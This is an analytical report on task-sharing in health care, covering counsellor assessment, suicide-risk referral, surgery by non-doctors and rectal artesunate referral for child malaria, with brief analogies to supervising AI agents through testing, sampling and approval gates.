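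Many programmes now test trainees with ENACT (Enhancing Assessment of Common Therapeutic factors). The trainee counsels an actor, and an assessor rates skills such as empathy, goal setting and assessment of harm. One version scores 18 skills from 1 to 3. *The effectiveness of Technology-assisted Cascade Training and Supervision of community health workers*, a trial protocol from Pakistan, sets a pass mark of 43 out of 54 and a minimum of 2 for every skill. Without that minimum, a trainee who scored 1 for assessing harm could still pass with 52.

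Programmes can also weaken the test by leaving items out. In *Using technology to scale-up training and supervision of community health workers*, researchers dropped the items on confidentiality and risk management because they considered them more clinical. A worker could then pass without showing that they could deal with a suicidal patient.

The WHO and UNICEF platform EQUIP includes ENACT and similar tests. *Perspectives on competency-based feedback for training non-specialists to deliver psychological interventions* explains that its rating system has four levels for each skill. Any unhelpful or harmful behaviour puts the trainee on the lowest level, no matter what else the trainee did well. A test of an AI agent could use the same rule, so that many good answers can't offset a dangerous one.

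### Rating recorded sessions

A role-play shows what counsellors can do when they know someone is assessing them. To check their everyday work, the Healthy Activity Program recorded sessions with patients' consent and picked 10% of the recordings at random. Every week, counsellors met in groups of four to six, and one of them led the meeting. They listened to a recording, scored it independently and then discussed it with the colleague who had treated the patient. Each counsellor also had individual supervision twice a month. Five local specialists oversaw the counsellors, and an international expert in behavioural activation oversaw the specialists.

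The rating scale has 15 items on the treatment, such as how well the counsellor explained it, and 10 on general skills, such as empathy and the use of open questions. Scores run from 0 (not done) to 4 (excellent). Singla and colleagues compared the ratings of experts, peers and the counsellors themselves as the programme moved from expert-led to peer-led supervision. These are the average scores for the depression treatment items:

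| Stage | Sessions | Experts | Peers | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with expert-led groups | 38 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Pilot, with peer-led groups | 30 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| First months of the trial | 29 | 2.21 | 2.32 | 2.40 |

Peers gave higher ratings than experts at first, but by the last stage the difference was small and no longer statistically significant. A sample of 29 sessions is too small to show that peers and experts rate equivalently. The full trial provides better evidence. Patel and colleagues report average ratings of 2.58 from peers and 2.55 from experts, based on 186 ratings from each group. An independent expert who rated 100 sessions gave a slightly higher average of 2.76.

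These averages do not show whether peers and experts agreed about individual sessions. Suppose experts give one session a 1 and another a 3, while peers give both a 2. The averages match, but the peers have missed the bad session. There is some sign of this in Goa, where experts' scores for general skills in the first months of the trial ranged from 1.60 to 4.00 and peers' only from 2.08 to 3.40. Part of the difference may come from averaging several peers' scores, which smooths out extremes. Peers also knew whose session they were rating and may have been reluctant to mark a colleague down.

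The experts' ratings were themselves an imperfect standard. When two experts rated the same 44 sessions, they agreed only moderately, with agreement of about 0.6 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

Some counsellors complained that the experts criticised them too much, and in group discussions they were more positive about supervision by peers. People who feel safe with their supervisors may be more willing to tell them about a problem, though Singla and colleagues did not test this.

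The Friendship Bench recorded every session, and its protocol had clinicians check recordings against a list of the treatment's essential parts. Reviewing 10% of sessions is a reasonable way to track a counsellor's usual standard, but if a counsellor mishandled a single disclosure of suicidal thoughts, there was a 90% chance that nobody would review that recording.

All the counsellors had supervision, so these trials can't show how much it contributed to patients' recovery. Other trials have compared forms of supervision directly.

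### Escalating suicide risk

Since supervisors hear few sessions, programmes have a separate rule for suicide risk that applies to every patient. Question 11 of the Friendship Bench screening questionnaire asks about suicidal thoughts. *Scaling up interventions for depression in sub-Saharan Africa* states that a "yes" to that question, or a total score of 11 or more, is a red flag. The worker must then immediately refer the patient to the worker's supervisor or to a team of a doctor, a nurse and a clinical psychologist.

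In an invented example, a woman scores 10 and answers "yes" to question 11. Her score is below the threshold, but her answer alone is enough for the supervisor to give her the PHQ-9. She scores 15 out of 27, which confirms depression. She can have medication locally and continue her sessions on the bench. Under the trial's protocol, she would also have gone to a clinical psychologist if she had scored 20 or more. If she had intended to kill herself, she would have gone to a hospital and not entered the trial.

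Like most of the STRETCH criteria, this rule requires little judgement from the worker, but it leads to many referrals. The average patient in the trial scored about 10.5 at enrolment, so a threshold of 11 probably covers a substantial share of them. This is feasible only because a health promotion officer sees them first, rather than one of the country's 10 psychiatrists.

MANAS counsellors referred patients at high risk of suicide to a psychiatrist, who visited about once a month and was otherwise available by phone. In a programme for young refugees, lay trauma counsellors ask about suicide but leave the full assessment to specialist services. *Readiness of Allied Professionals to Join the Mental Health Workforce* cites a pilot study of that programme in which 48% of 55 participants had suicidal thoughts or plans. *A suicide safety protocol with vulnerable populations with chronic physical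 health conditions* found elevated risk in nearly 6% of displaced Myanmar adults studied in Thailand. A programme therefore has to estimate how many of its own clients will need referral before deciding how many specialists it needs.

Information on how often counsellors used these rules is incomplete. *Trained lay health workers reduce common mental disorder symptoms* (Munetsi, Simms and colleagues, 2018) found that 75 of the 573 Friendship Bench trial patients (13%) had suicidal thoughts at the start. Of these, 38 were at clinics with counsellors, and the red-flag rule would have covered all of them. Fifteen patients at those clinics went on to specialist care and received an antidepressant, compared with 34 at the other clinics. But these figures include patients referred for other reasons and leave out anyone a supervisor assessed and kept at the clinic.

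In the Healthy Activity Program, 48 of 230 patients (21%) reported suicidal thoughts or attempts during the three months of follow-up. Of the 169 patients who completed treatment or left it by agreement, counsellors referred seven to specialists. Many people with passing thoughts of suicide do not need a specialist, so the difference between these figures does not prove that counsellors failed to refer anyone who needed one.

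Neither trial reports how many warnings counsellors missed. To find out, someone would have to reassess a sample of the patients whom counsellors had not referred. Similarly, someone would have to review a sample of the cases an AI agent did not escalate to find those it should have, because a log of its escalations does not include them.

The limited evidence on suicide risk is reassuring. Patients with suicidal thoughts at the start of the Friendship Bench trial improved about as much as the others. Six months later, 2.3% of the counsellors' patients had such thoughts, compared with 12.3% in the comparison group. Suicide attempts were too rare to compare. There were four with counsellors and three without in the Healthy Activity Program, and four with and six without in MANAS. None of the deaths in MANAS was a suicide.

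### AI that rates or coaches counsellors

An AI system could rate every recorded session instead of one in ten, which would make rare mistakes much easier to find. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (October 2026) described a language model that judges whether a therapist met each item on a rating scale and picks out the relevant passages. A model then writes one sentence of praise and a specific suggestion for each of the three weakest areas. A supervisor can check a rating against the quoted passages without listening to the whole session.

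*Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026) compared several language models' ratings of 49 transcripts with a human supervisor's ratings. The aim was to choose a model that could give trainees feedback while they practised on a simulated patient. Agreement with a single supervisor is a limited standard, given how much the experts in Goa differed from one another.

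*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) is a randomised study of AI coaching in which more than 90 novice counsellors practised with simulated patients. Those who received AI feedback used it to find better phrasing and to check that they were conveying what they meant, but did not accept every suggestion.

No trial appears to have tested AI ratings of lay counsellors in a task-sharing programme. Such a trial should measure whether the AI identifies the same weak sessions as experts, and whether it detects a patient's mention of suicide that the counsellor did not follow up.

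## Operations and abortions performed by non-doctors

A surgical mistake is harder to put right than a bad counselling session, which a lay counsellor can often make up for at the next one. Even so, people without medical degrees in several African and Asian countries repair hernias, perform abortions and deliver babies by caesarean section. Randomised trials have compared their results with doctors' for hernia repair and early abortion. The evidence on caesareans comes from observational studies, which are harder to interpret because patients were not randomly assigned to operators.

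### Hernia repair in Sierra Leone

An inguinal hernia is a bulge in the groin where tissue pushes through a weak spot in the muscle wall. *Outcomes After Elective Inguinal Hernia Repair Performed by Associate Clinicians* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at a rural hospital in Sierra Leone, a country with less than one surgeon per 100,000 people. The trial randomly assigned 230 men to have a hernia repaired by a doctor or by an associate clinician, a health worker whose education falls between a nurse's and a doctor's. Five doctors and six associate clinicians operated, all using a synthetic mesh to reinforce the muscle wall.

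The researchers were willing to accept a recurrence rate up to 5 percentage points higher with associate clinicians than with doctors. Within a year, the hernia had returned in one of the associate clinicians' 109 patients (0.9%) and seven of the doctors' 102 (6.9%). The difference was −6.0 points (95% confidence interval −11.2 to −0.7), so the associate clinicians met the standard and also did better than the doctors. About 30% of patients in each group had a complication in the first two weeks, most often a collection of blood or fluid. Ashley, Ashley and colleagues followed the men for five years (*Outcomes after elective inguinal hernia repair with mesh performed by associate clinicians*, 2025). By then, there had been two recurrences in the associate clinicians' group and eight in the doctors', a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers attributed no deaths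 to the surgery.

The trial is good evidence that these associate clinicians were no worse than these doctors, but weak evidence that associate clinicians are better in general. One or two doctors with poor technique could account for most of the seven recurrences. The analysis also treated patients as independent, although each operator treated about 21. If outcomes among the same operator's patients had a correlation of 0.02, the effective sample would be about 30% smaller. In a Ghanaian study that Ashley and colleagues cite, hernias returned in only 0.9% of the patients of non-specialist doctors.

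The associate clinicians also had more surgical training, having completed a three-year programme. The doctors had learned surgery mainly during their internships, which Ashley and colleagues suspect prepared them poorly. A medical degree therefore did not reliably indicate who could do this operation well.

*Standardised Competency-Based Training of Medical Doctors and Associate Clinicians in Inguinal Repair* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) describes how the operators qualified for the trial. All 13 trainees already repaired hernias by stitching the tissue together, and half of them had done at least 55 such repairs. After a day of theory, they assisted at mesh repairs and then led them with a consultant surgeon in the operating theatre. The consultant took over if a case was too difficult. To qualify, a trainee had to score at least 4 out of 5 overall on two operations, and two consultants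 had to observe them separately.

Trainees led five or six operations on average before the consultants decided whether they could operate independently. Eleven qualified and two failed. Both who failed were doctors, so they would have been approved under a rule based on professional title.

The training may have harmed some patients even with a consultant present. Ashley and colleagues report wound infections in 8.5% of training patients and 3.1% of trial patients. But the main trial report lists ten infections among trial patients instead of seven, which raises their rate to 4.4% and makes the difference no longer statistically significant. Five years later, 13.2% of training patients reported recent pain from the surgery, compared with 4.8% of trial patients. Recurrence rates were similar.

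### First-trimester abortion in South Africa and Vietnam

In manual vacuum aspiration, the operator empties the uterus by suction through the cervix. WHO's policy brief *Mid-level health-care providers are a safe alternative to doctors* (2008) summarises a trial in which Warriner and colleagues compared doctors with "mid-level providers" (nurses, midwives and doctor assistants) for this procedure. They randomised 2,894 women, all at least 18 and less than 12 weeks pregnant, at eight clinics with 25 providers in all. The mid-level providers had government training and accreditation. The researchers would treat the groups as equivalent if their complication rates differed by no more than 4.5 percentage points.

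| Country | Mid-level providers | Doctors | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4 (0.4 to 2.7) |
| Vietnam | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0 (−1.2 to 1.1) |

Mid-level providers met the standard in both countries, but in South Africa the whole interval lies above zero, so they did measurably worse there. Alblas, Hoffman and colleagues report in *Comparison of the safety and satisfaction of first trimester abortions* that seven women had tissue left in the uterus and one had an infection. That is about one extra complication for every 70 women. None of the complications in either country required admission to hospital.

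The margin of 4.5 percentage points was generous, because with a complication rate of 1.2% among doctors, it would allow a rate of 5.7% among mid-level providers, almost five times as high. A health ministry might reasonably accept that margin for a treatable complication if the alternative is an unsafe abortion, but it would be a poor standard for a permanent injury.

Barnard, Kim and colleagues point out in *Doctors or mid-level providers for abortion* (2015) that the people who assessed complications knew who had performed each abortion. In both countries, the doctors also had about three more years' experience than the mid-level providers, which might explain the South African difference. The clinics belonged to the charity Marie Stopes International (UCT News, *Safe abortions a global option*, 2007), so results in crowded public hospitals might be worse.

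Barnard and colleagues combined three non-randomised studies and found that abortions by mid-level providers were 2.25 times as likely to fail as those by doctors (confidence interval 1.38 to 3.68). About 7 in 1,000 failed, compared with 3 in 1,000 for doctors. Most of the women were in one Californian study of 11,487 abortions, *Safety of aspiration abortion performed by nurse practitioners* (Weitz, Taylor and colleagues, 2013). The non-doctors in that study were newly trained and averaged 1.5 years' experience, compared with 14 for the doctors. Inexperience is therefore a plausible explanation for the higher failure rate, but Barnard and colleagues rated the evidence as very low quality and did not adjust for differences between patients.

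### Caesarean sections

A caesarean is a bigger operation, often an emergency, and the operator has two patients. *A comparison of clinical officers with medical doctors* (Wilson, Lissauer and colleagues, 2011) combined six studies of 16,018 women in Africa. It compared the odds of events, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events, an odds ratio is close to a risk ratio.

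| Outcome | Studies | Odds ratio, clinical officers against doctors (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mother died | 6 | 1.46 (0.78 to 2.75) |
| Baby died | 5 | 1.31 (0.87 to 1.95) |
| Wound infection | 2 | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.47) |
| Wound reopened | 3 | 1.89 (1.21 to 2.95) |

The differences in deaths were not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with nearly three times the odds of a mother's death. The worse wound results may reflect technique, since in one of the studies, from Mozambique, 97% of caesareans used a vertical incision, which is more likely to reopen than a horizontal one. Wilson and colleagues suggest more training. In a Malawian comparison they cite, 2.4% of mothers died when the clinical officer giving the anaesthetic had no formal training in anaesthesia, and 0.9% died when the officer had that training.

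Newer studies do not include a randomised trial of caesareans. The review *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* found only one randomised trial of any kind, the hernia trial. *A cross‐sectional study of caesarean deliveries* (Westendorp, Jalloh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 cohort study from Sierra Leone, in which van Duinen and colleagues found that associate clinicians were non-inferior to doctors on mothers' deaths after caesareans.

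*Equivalence between physicians and associate clinicians* examined 1,290 women in Tanzania and Malawi who had a urogenital fistula, an abnormal opening between the urinary and genital tracts, after a caesarean. Surgical injury caused 24.6% of the fistulas in the associate clinicians' cases and 29.2% in the doctors'. Prolonged labour caused the rest. Because every woman in the study had a fistula, the study can't show how often either group's caesareans caused one.

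### How case selection distorts comparisons

As in the Malawian HIV programme, workers who treat the sicker patients can look less skilled than they are. The invented figures below show how large this effect could be for caesareans. A group of doctors and a group of clinical officers each perform 1,000 caesareans, but 400 of the doctors' cases are complicated, compared with 100 of the clinical officers'.

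| Operators | Deaths in routine cases | Deaths in complicated cases | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 6 of 600 (1%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 26 (2.6%) |
| Clinical officers, if equally skilled | 9 of 900 (1%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 14 (1.4%) |
| Clinical officers, if twice as dangerous | 18 of 900 (2%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 28 (2.8%) |

If clinical officers were as skilled as doctors, their overall death rate would appear to be almost half the doctors' rate. If each kind of patient were actually twice as likely to die under a clinical officer as under a doctor, the two overall rates would look nearly the same.

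The cases that doctors and associate clinicians treat can differ enough to affect comparisons of their death rates. In Malawi, Chilopora, Pereira and colleagues found that 0.7% of women died after a caesarean alone, but 10.2% died if the surgeon also had to repair a ruptured uterus (*Postoperative outcome of caesarean sections and other major emergency obstetric surgery*, 2007). In the nine Sierra Leonean hospitals that Westendorp and colleagues studied, 3.1% of the doctors' caesareans involved a ruptured uterus, compared with 1.1% of the associate clinicians'. If both groups were equally skilled and the Malawian death rates applied, that difference alone would produce death rates of about 1.0% for doctors and 0.8% for associate clinicians.

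Differences in patients can also bias comparisons in favour of doctors. In the Mozambican study, doctors performed all the planned caesareans, which are safer than emergencies. In another Malawian study, clinical officers' patients had twice the odds of death of doctors' patients (odds ratio 2.01), but the ratio fell to 1.40 (0.70 to 2.90) after the researchers adjusted for rural setting, haemorrhage and other factors. The two groups may also work in different hospitals. In *A cost-effectiveness study of caesarean-section deliveries*, Hounton, Newlands and colleagues (2009) report that obstetricians in Burkina Faso performed 53% of their caesareans in national hospitals, while clinical officers performed none there.

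Adding together the two studies of wound infection in the meta-analysis exaggerates the difference between clinical officers and doctors. The combined infection rate is 5.8% for clinical officers and 1.6% for doctors, more than three times as high, but within the separate studies the clinical officers' rate was only 1.3 and 2.0 times the doctors'. Most of the clinical officers' operations were in Malawi, where infections were common whoever operated, and most of the doctors' were in Burkina Faso, where infections were rare. Wilson and colleagues avoided this error by comparing operators within each study before combining the results.

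The objection is sound, but it does not establish which group the caesarean studies favour. Staff in Sierra Leone follow no formal protocol when deciding who operates. The choice depends mainly on who is available and how experienced they are, and at one regional hospital associate clinicians performed 96% of the caesareans. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences between the groups. An organisation comparing an AI agent with its staff can often avoid this problem by assigning tasks at random, at least where either could do them safely.

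### What the safe trials had in common

The hernia and abortion trials each covered one narrow procedure. The operators had specific training in it, and the hernia surgeons had also done many similar repairs. The researchers selected patients in advance. They screened 918 men for the hernia training and trial combined, and 531 did not meet the criteria, which included having a first hernia that could be pushed back into place and no serious illness. Help was also close by, as the hernia patients were in a hospital and saw a doctor before they went home. In the abortion trial, doctors and mid-level providers worked at the same clinics and could consult each other freely.

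Both trials tested whether non-doctors did as well as doctors with all these conditions in place. Neither trial varied the conditions, so the importance of each one is an inference. Patient selection has the strongest support, because death rates in Malawi were much higher for complicated operations. The hernia training results and the Malawian anaesthesia figures are some evidence for supervised practice, but neither comparison was randomised.

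The evidence for limiting non-doctors to one narrow procedure is mostly indirect. *Bridging the human resource gap in surgical and anesthesia care* cites a meta-analysis of male circumcision, another narrow procedure, in which non-doctors' patients had no more bleeding or infection than doctors' patients. But neither that meta-analysis nor the hernia and abortion trials compared operators who do one procedure with similar operators who do many.

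There is even less evidence on how close a doctor must be. Barnard and colleagues describe a Nepalese trial of abortion with pills in which researchers gave nurses and midwives separate waiting areas and examination rooms to limit their contact with doctors. When Barnard and colleagues combined this trial with a Swedish one, they found no significant difference in failures between doctors and the nurses and midwives (risk ratio 0.81, 0.48 to 1.36). But the Nepalese trial took place in district hospitals, and giving pills requires no surgical skill.

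### Whether irreversible acts always need prior approval

Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter control of irreversible actions. Consultants watched the hernia surgeons closely during training and then authorised them to perform one kind of operation. The consultants did not approve each repair, although a simple version of the recommendation would require a qualified person to approve every irreversible act in advance.

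The research team examined each man and decided whether he was suitable before assigning him to an operator. The trial is therefore evidence for letting associate clinicians operate alone on suitable patients, but not for letting them decide alone who is suitable. Clinical officers who perform caesareans often have the authority to do both, though the evidence that this is safe is much weaker. In Malawi they are licensed to practise independently, and at one unit in Zaire nurses performed caesareans for a year without a doctor.

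Prior approval also would not have prevented many of the errors in these studies. A doctor who approves an operation can catch a wrong diagnosis or an unsuitable patient, but cannot prevent a badly placed mesh or a poorly closed wound. Supervised practice and a test of competence protect better against such mistakes. Waiting for approval can also do irreversible harm, because a woman in obstructed labour may die before a doctor can be reached.

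Whether an act can be undone is still a useful criterion for setting scope, but whether a mistake can be repaired matters as much. An abortion cannot be undone, but a second aspiration can remove tissue left behind, whereas nothing can repair a death after a caesarean. Of the 15 hernia patients in the training and trial whose hernias returned within a year, 13 had another operation, although three of those repairs also failed.

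A company could apply the same distinction to an AI agent that pays suppliers. Once staff have checked enough of the agent's payments, the company might let it pay small invoices that match an existing order, because the company can usually recover an overpayment from a regular supplier. It should keep an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person, before deleting the only copy of the company's accounts.

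## Village health workers referring children with severe malaria

A village health worker who sees a child with severe malaria may be hours from anyone able to treat it, whereas the associate clinicians who repaired hernias in Sierra Leone worked in a hospital with doctors close by. The disease can kill within hours of the first signs of severity. In parts of Africa, village health workers can give the child one dose of a malaria drug before sending the family to a larger health facility. Researchers who followed this arrangement in three countries found that many children never reached such a facility and that many who did got incomplete treatment.

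### The danger-sign rule

The drug is rectal artesunate, a suppository for children who cannot reliably swallow medicine. Lengeler, Burri and colleagues (2022), in *Community access to rectal artesunate for malaria (CARAMAL)*, describe the rule for using it. It covers children under five who have a fever, or have recently had one, and who show at least one danger sign:

- convulsions
- unusual sleepiness or unconsciousness
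- inability to drink or feed
- repeated vomiting.

The worker gives one 100 mg suppository to a child under three, or two to an older child, and immediately refers the child to a facility that can give injections. Facility staff should give artesunate injections for at least 24 hours and then, once the child can swallow, a three-day course of artemisinin-based combination therapy (ACT), which pairs a drug from the same family as artesunate with a second malaria drug. The suppository quickly kills most of the parasites but does not clear the infection, so a child who misses the ACT can fall ill again.

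Like the suicide question in the Friendship Bench questionnaire, a danger sign requires little judgement from the worker. But the same signs occur in other diseases. *Severe malaria* (White, 2022) estimates that about a third of African children diagnosed with severe malaria have another illness, usually sepsis. Artesunate does not treat sepsis, so these children gain nothing from the dose and depend entirely on the referral.

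### The randomised trial

Gomes and colleagues published the main trial of rectal artesunate in 2009. Village residents with little medical training in Bangladesh, Ghana and Tanzania gave patients either artesunate or a placebo and then referred them. *Pharmacokinetic Study of Rectal Artesunate in Children with Severe Malaria in Africa* reports that the risk ratio for death among 8,050 children aged six months to six years was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.93), so those given artesunate were about a quarter less likely to die than those given the placebo. Among 4,018 older children and adults, all in Bangladesh, the risk ratio was 2.21 (1.18 to 4.15). A later review attributed that increase to chance, but WHO recommends the drug only for children under six.

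The benefit was clearest when children took a long time to reach a clinic. Among African children who had not reached one within six hours, 2.0% of those given artesunate died or had a permanent disability, compared with 3.9% of those given the placebo. Among children who arrived sooner, the figures were 2.6% and 3.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

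In the African sites, 87% of patients reached a referral facility, and Lengeler and colleagues point out that some of them got transport. The trial is therefore good evidence that the drug saves young children when most referrals succeed. It did not show how well an ordinary health service would manage the rest of the treatment.

### The CARAMAL study

The CARAMAL project (Community Access to Rectal Artesunate for Malaria) tracked the introduction of rectal artesunate in remote parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2020. Health authorities trained village health workers and supplied the drug with help from UNICEF. The project did not support referral or treatment afterwards (Olumese, 2023, *WHO Update on Rectal Artesunate for Pre-referral Treatment in Children*).

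*Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children* (Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues, 2022) reports on 6,286 children under five who had a danger sign and a positive malaria test. Community health workers or staff at small health centres saw them first. Researchers recorded treatment at the main referral facilities and visited each family after 28 days. The case fatality rate is the share of children who had died by then.

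| | Congo | Nigeria | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the analysis | 2,011 | 589 | 3,686 |
| Received the drug, after roll-out | 88% | 52% | 70% |
| Completed referral | 65% | 41% | 57% |
| Received both an injection and ACT after referral | 64% | 0% | 46% |
| Case fatality rate before roll-out | 6.6% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Case fatality rate after roll-out | 6.7% | 16.1% | 0.7% |

Uganda's treatment figure is based on what caregivers remembered and includes care at facilities the researchers did not monitor, so it is not comparable with the other two.

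The three health systems differed greatly. The Nigerian area had three referral hospitals for about 130,000 children under five, while the Ugandan area had 20 referral facilities for about 200,000. The Ugandan area also had 5,100 community health workers, compared with 500 in the Nigerian area and 42 in the Congolese one. Families who live near a health worker may seek help earlier, which could partly explain why so few Ugandan children died.

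Only the Nigerian death rate changed significantly. Hetzel and colleagues go too far in concluding that the drug "had no beneficial effect on child survival". In the Congo, 20 of 304 children died before the roll-out and 115 of 1,707 afterwards, a risk ratio of 1.02. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.62, and allowing for clustering would widen it. The data are therefore compatible with a 26% fall, as in the randomised trial.

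### The arithmetic of the referral chain

After the first dose, a child gets the rest of the intended treatment only if every later step succeeds, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step. In the Congo, the study found that 65% of children completed referral, and 63.8% of those whose treatment the researchers observed received both an injection and ACT. Multiplying the two gives 41%, so about six in ten children missed at least part of the treatment meant to follow the first dose.

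The 41% figure is based on the assumption that children who went to other facilities got equally good care. If we count only the children whom researchers saw receive both treatments, the figure is about 39%.

Each rate in such a chain has to apply to the children who completed the previous step. Of the Congolese children, 88% received the suppository, and 44.9% of those also got an injection and ACT, so about 40% got all three treatments. Multiplying 88% by 41% would give only 36%, because the 41% is not limited to children who received the suppository. Among those who did not receive it, 22.1% got an injection and ACT.

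Even if the Congo had matched the trial's 87% for referral, only 56% of children would have received both treatments if hospital care had stayed the same. For 80% of children to complete referral and receive treatment, each step would have to succeed about 89% of the time.

In Nigeria, none of the 177 referred children whom researchers monitored received ACT in hospital, so the product is zero, though some may have taken it at home. *Health worker compliance with severe malaria treatment guidelines* (Signorell, Awor and colleagues, 2023) examined a larger group that included children who went straight to a referral facility. Nigerian hospitals prescribed ACT at discharge to 229 of the 421 children in that group with detailed records (54%), but the researchers could not confirm that every family obtained it. Of the referred children's caregivers who answered a question about payment, 72% had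 to pay for medicines, although artesunate and ACT should have been free.

Even the Congolese figure overstates how many children were fully treated, because Signorell and colleagues counted treatment as appropriate if the child had at least one dose of each drug. WHO's *The use of rectal artesunate as a pre-referral treatment* (2022) states that under 10% of the enrolled children in all three countries completed the full course, presumably using a stricter definition.

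Reaching a facility did not guarantee survival. Of the Congolese children who died, 73% died in a health facility and 17% on the way to one. Children who did not complete referral were less likely to die than those who arrived promptly, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.20 (0.10 to 0.39). This does not mean that referral was harmful, because families were probably more willing to stay at home when a child was recovering, although that child still needed ACT.

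### Whether the first dose delayed referral

Rectal artesunate can make a child look better within hours, which might persuade a family that the journey is unnecessary. Hetzel and colleagues report evidence that the drug reduced referral completion in the Congo and Nigeria. Signorell and colleagues mention lower completion among treated children in all three countries after the drug's roll-out.

*Compliance With Referral Advice After Treatment With Prereferral Rectal Artesunate* (Siribie, Ajayi and colleagues, 2016) found that 90% of 179 children in three African countries still completed referral after receiving the drug. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether more children would have gone without the drug.

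*The CARAMAL study could not assess the effectiveness of rectal artesunate* (Watson, Peto and White, 2023) argues that the study cannot support any causal conclusion about the drug. The main objection is that health workers may have saved it for the sickest children. In Nigeria, where supplies were unreliable, 19.7% of the children who received it died, compared with 7.7% of those who did not. The children who received it were also more likely to have had convulsions (78% against 60%). Hetzel and colleagues adjusted for convulsions but had no clinical assessment of how ill each child was.

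Watson and colleagues also doubt that an effective malaria drug could double deaths within 48 hours. In Nigeria, 9% of treated children died in that time, compared with 4% of the others. This early gap accounts for five of the 12 percentage points separating the groups' death rates, so poor care later could still have contributed to the difference.

The patients also changed over time. In Nigeria, community health workers enrolled more than two-thirds of the children before the roll-out. Afterwards, small health centres enrolled more than half, and their patients tended to be sicker. The COVID-19 pandemic began during the later period, and publicity about the new drug may have attracted families with very ill children. The change in where children enrolled cannot explain the whole increase in the death rate, because the rate rose in both groups, 3.5-fold among children enrolled by community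 health workers and 2.6-fold among those enrolled at health centres.

One of the main results also contained a statistical error. Hetzel and colleagues reported that Congolese children who received the drug had three times the odds of death (odds ratio 3.06, 1.35 to 6.92), after adjusting for referral and hospital treatment. Both happen after the dose, and adjusting for them can distort the estimate, because the drug may affect whether a child reaches hospital and a child who dies on the way cannot be treated there. Without that adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.96 (0.88 to 4.35), which is not statistically significant.

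In *Pre-referral rectal artesunate is no “magic bullet” in weak health systems* (Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues, 2023), the CARAMAL researchers concede this error but say they never claimed that the drug caused the deaths. They say that local authorities would not have accepted a trial that withheld the drug or delayed its introduction. They also argue that confounding could not have been severe enough to hide a substantial benefit, but this is hard to establish because the study recorded so little about how ill the children were.

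The objection about sicker children explains low referral completion less convincingly. Families were less likely to complete referral if they did not think the child was fatally ill, so if the sickest children got the drug, more of them should have arrived. But children who died on the way did not count as arriving, which would lower the rate among the sickest. False reassurance therefore remains a plausible but unproven explanation. An independent review for WHO (Olumese) similarly found that the study's design left its results on both deaths and referral open to bias.

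### Bicycle ambulances in Zambia

*Use of rectal artesunate for severe malaria at the community level, Zambia* (Green, Quigley and colleagues, 2019) describes a project in Serenje District that supported every stage of referral, from the village to the health facility. The project trained volunteers to give rectal artesunate and provided bicycles with covered trailers to carry patients. Communities set up food banks and emergency savings schemes to help families make the journey. The project also trained staff at the receiving facilities and helped the district supply them with injectable artesunate, which none of the facilities had at the start.

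Volunteers gave the drug to all 1,215 children they suspected of having severe malaria, and 72% of the children brought back a form from the facility confirming the visit. In areas with emergency transport, 71% of suspected severe cases travelled by bicycle ambulance. Among children with confirmed severe malaria at the eight facilities, the case fatality rate fell from 8% (18 of 224) in the year before the project to 0.5% (3 of 619) during it.

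The project had no control group, and the large increase in cases suggests that volunteers were finding milder ones. The facilities recorded 190 severe cases and 14 deaths from November 2016 to March 2017, and 619 cases and three deaths in the same months a year later. If the additional children had all been mildly ill and survived, the death rate would have fallen from 7.4% to 2.3% without any improvement in care. Milder cases cannot explain why the number of deaths also fell, but the figures exclude children who died in their villages. Peto, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *WHO should accelerate, not stall, rectal artesunate deployment for pre-referral treatment*, consider both the Zambian fall and the Nigerian rise implausibly large.

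The project later expanded to ten districts. *Rectal artesunate for severe malaria, implementation research, Zambia* (Green, Quigley and colleagues, 2023) reports that the case fatality rate fell from 3.1% to 0.5% in the two districts with the most support and from 6.2% to 0.6% in the other eight. Only two of those eight got new bicycle ambulances, so transport alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Drug supplies also improved at the receiving facilities in the eight districts. Only one of 22 surveyed facilities had all four main malaria drugs in stock in July 2020, compared with 19 of 24 in October 2021. These comparisons have no control group either, but they suggest that referral can work without bicycle ambulances if the facility is ready to treat the child.

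### WHO's halt and its revised guidance

In January 2022, before the CARAMAL results appeared in a journal, WHO advised countries that had not introduced rectal artesunate to wait for further guidance. It told countries already using the drug to review its use urgently and encouraged them not to expand it. One concern was that giving children artesunate without ACT might help resistant parasites spread.

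Hetzel and colleagues stress that the advice was not binding and that several countries kept buying the drug. However, White, Peto and Watson (2024) report in *Rectal artesunate* that deployment declined sharply after purchases peaked at 3.9 million capsules in 2021. They estimate that the decline led to more than 10,000 additional child deaths in 2022 and 2023. Their estimate assumes that purchases would otherwise have kept rising and that the drug saves one life for every 241 patients treated. That figure comes from the trial's overall death rates of 2.5% with artesunate and 3% with placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate is therefore very uncertain, but halting a drug that probably works could easily have led to deaths.

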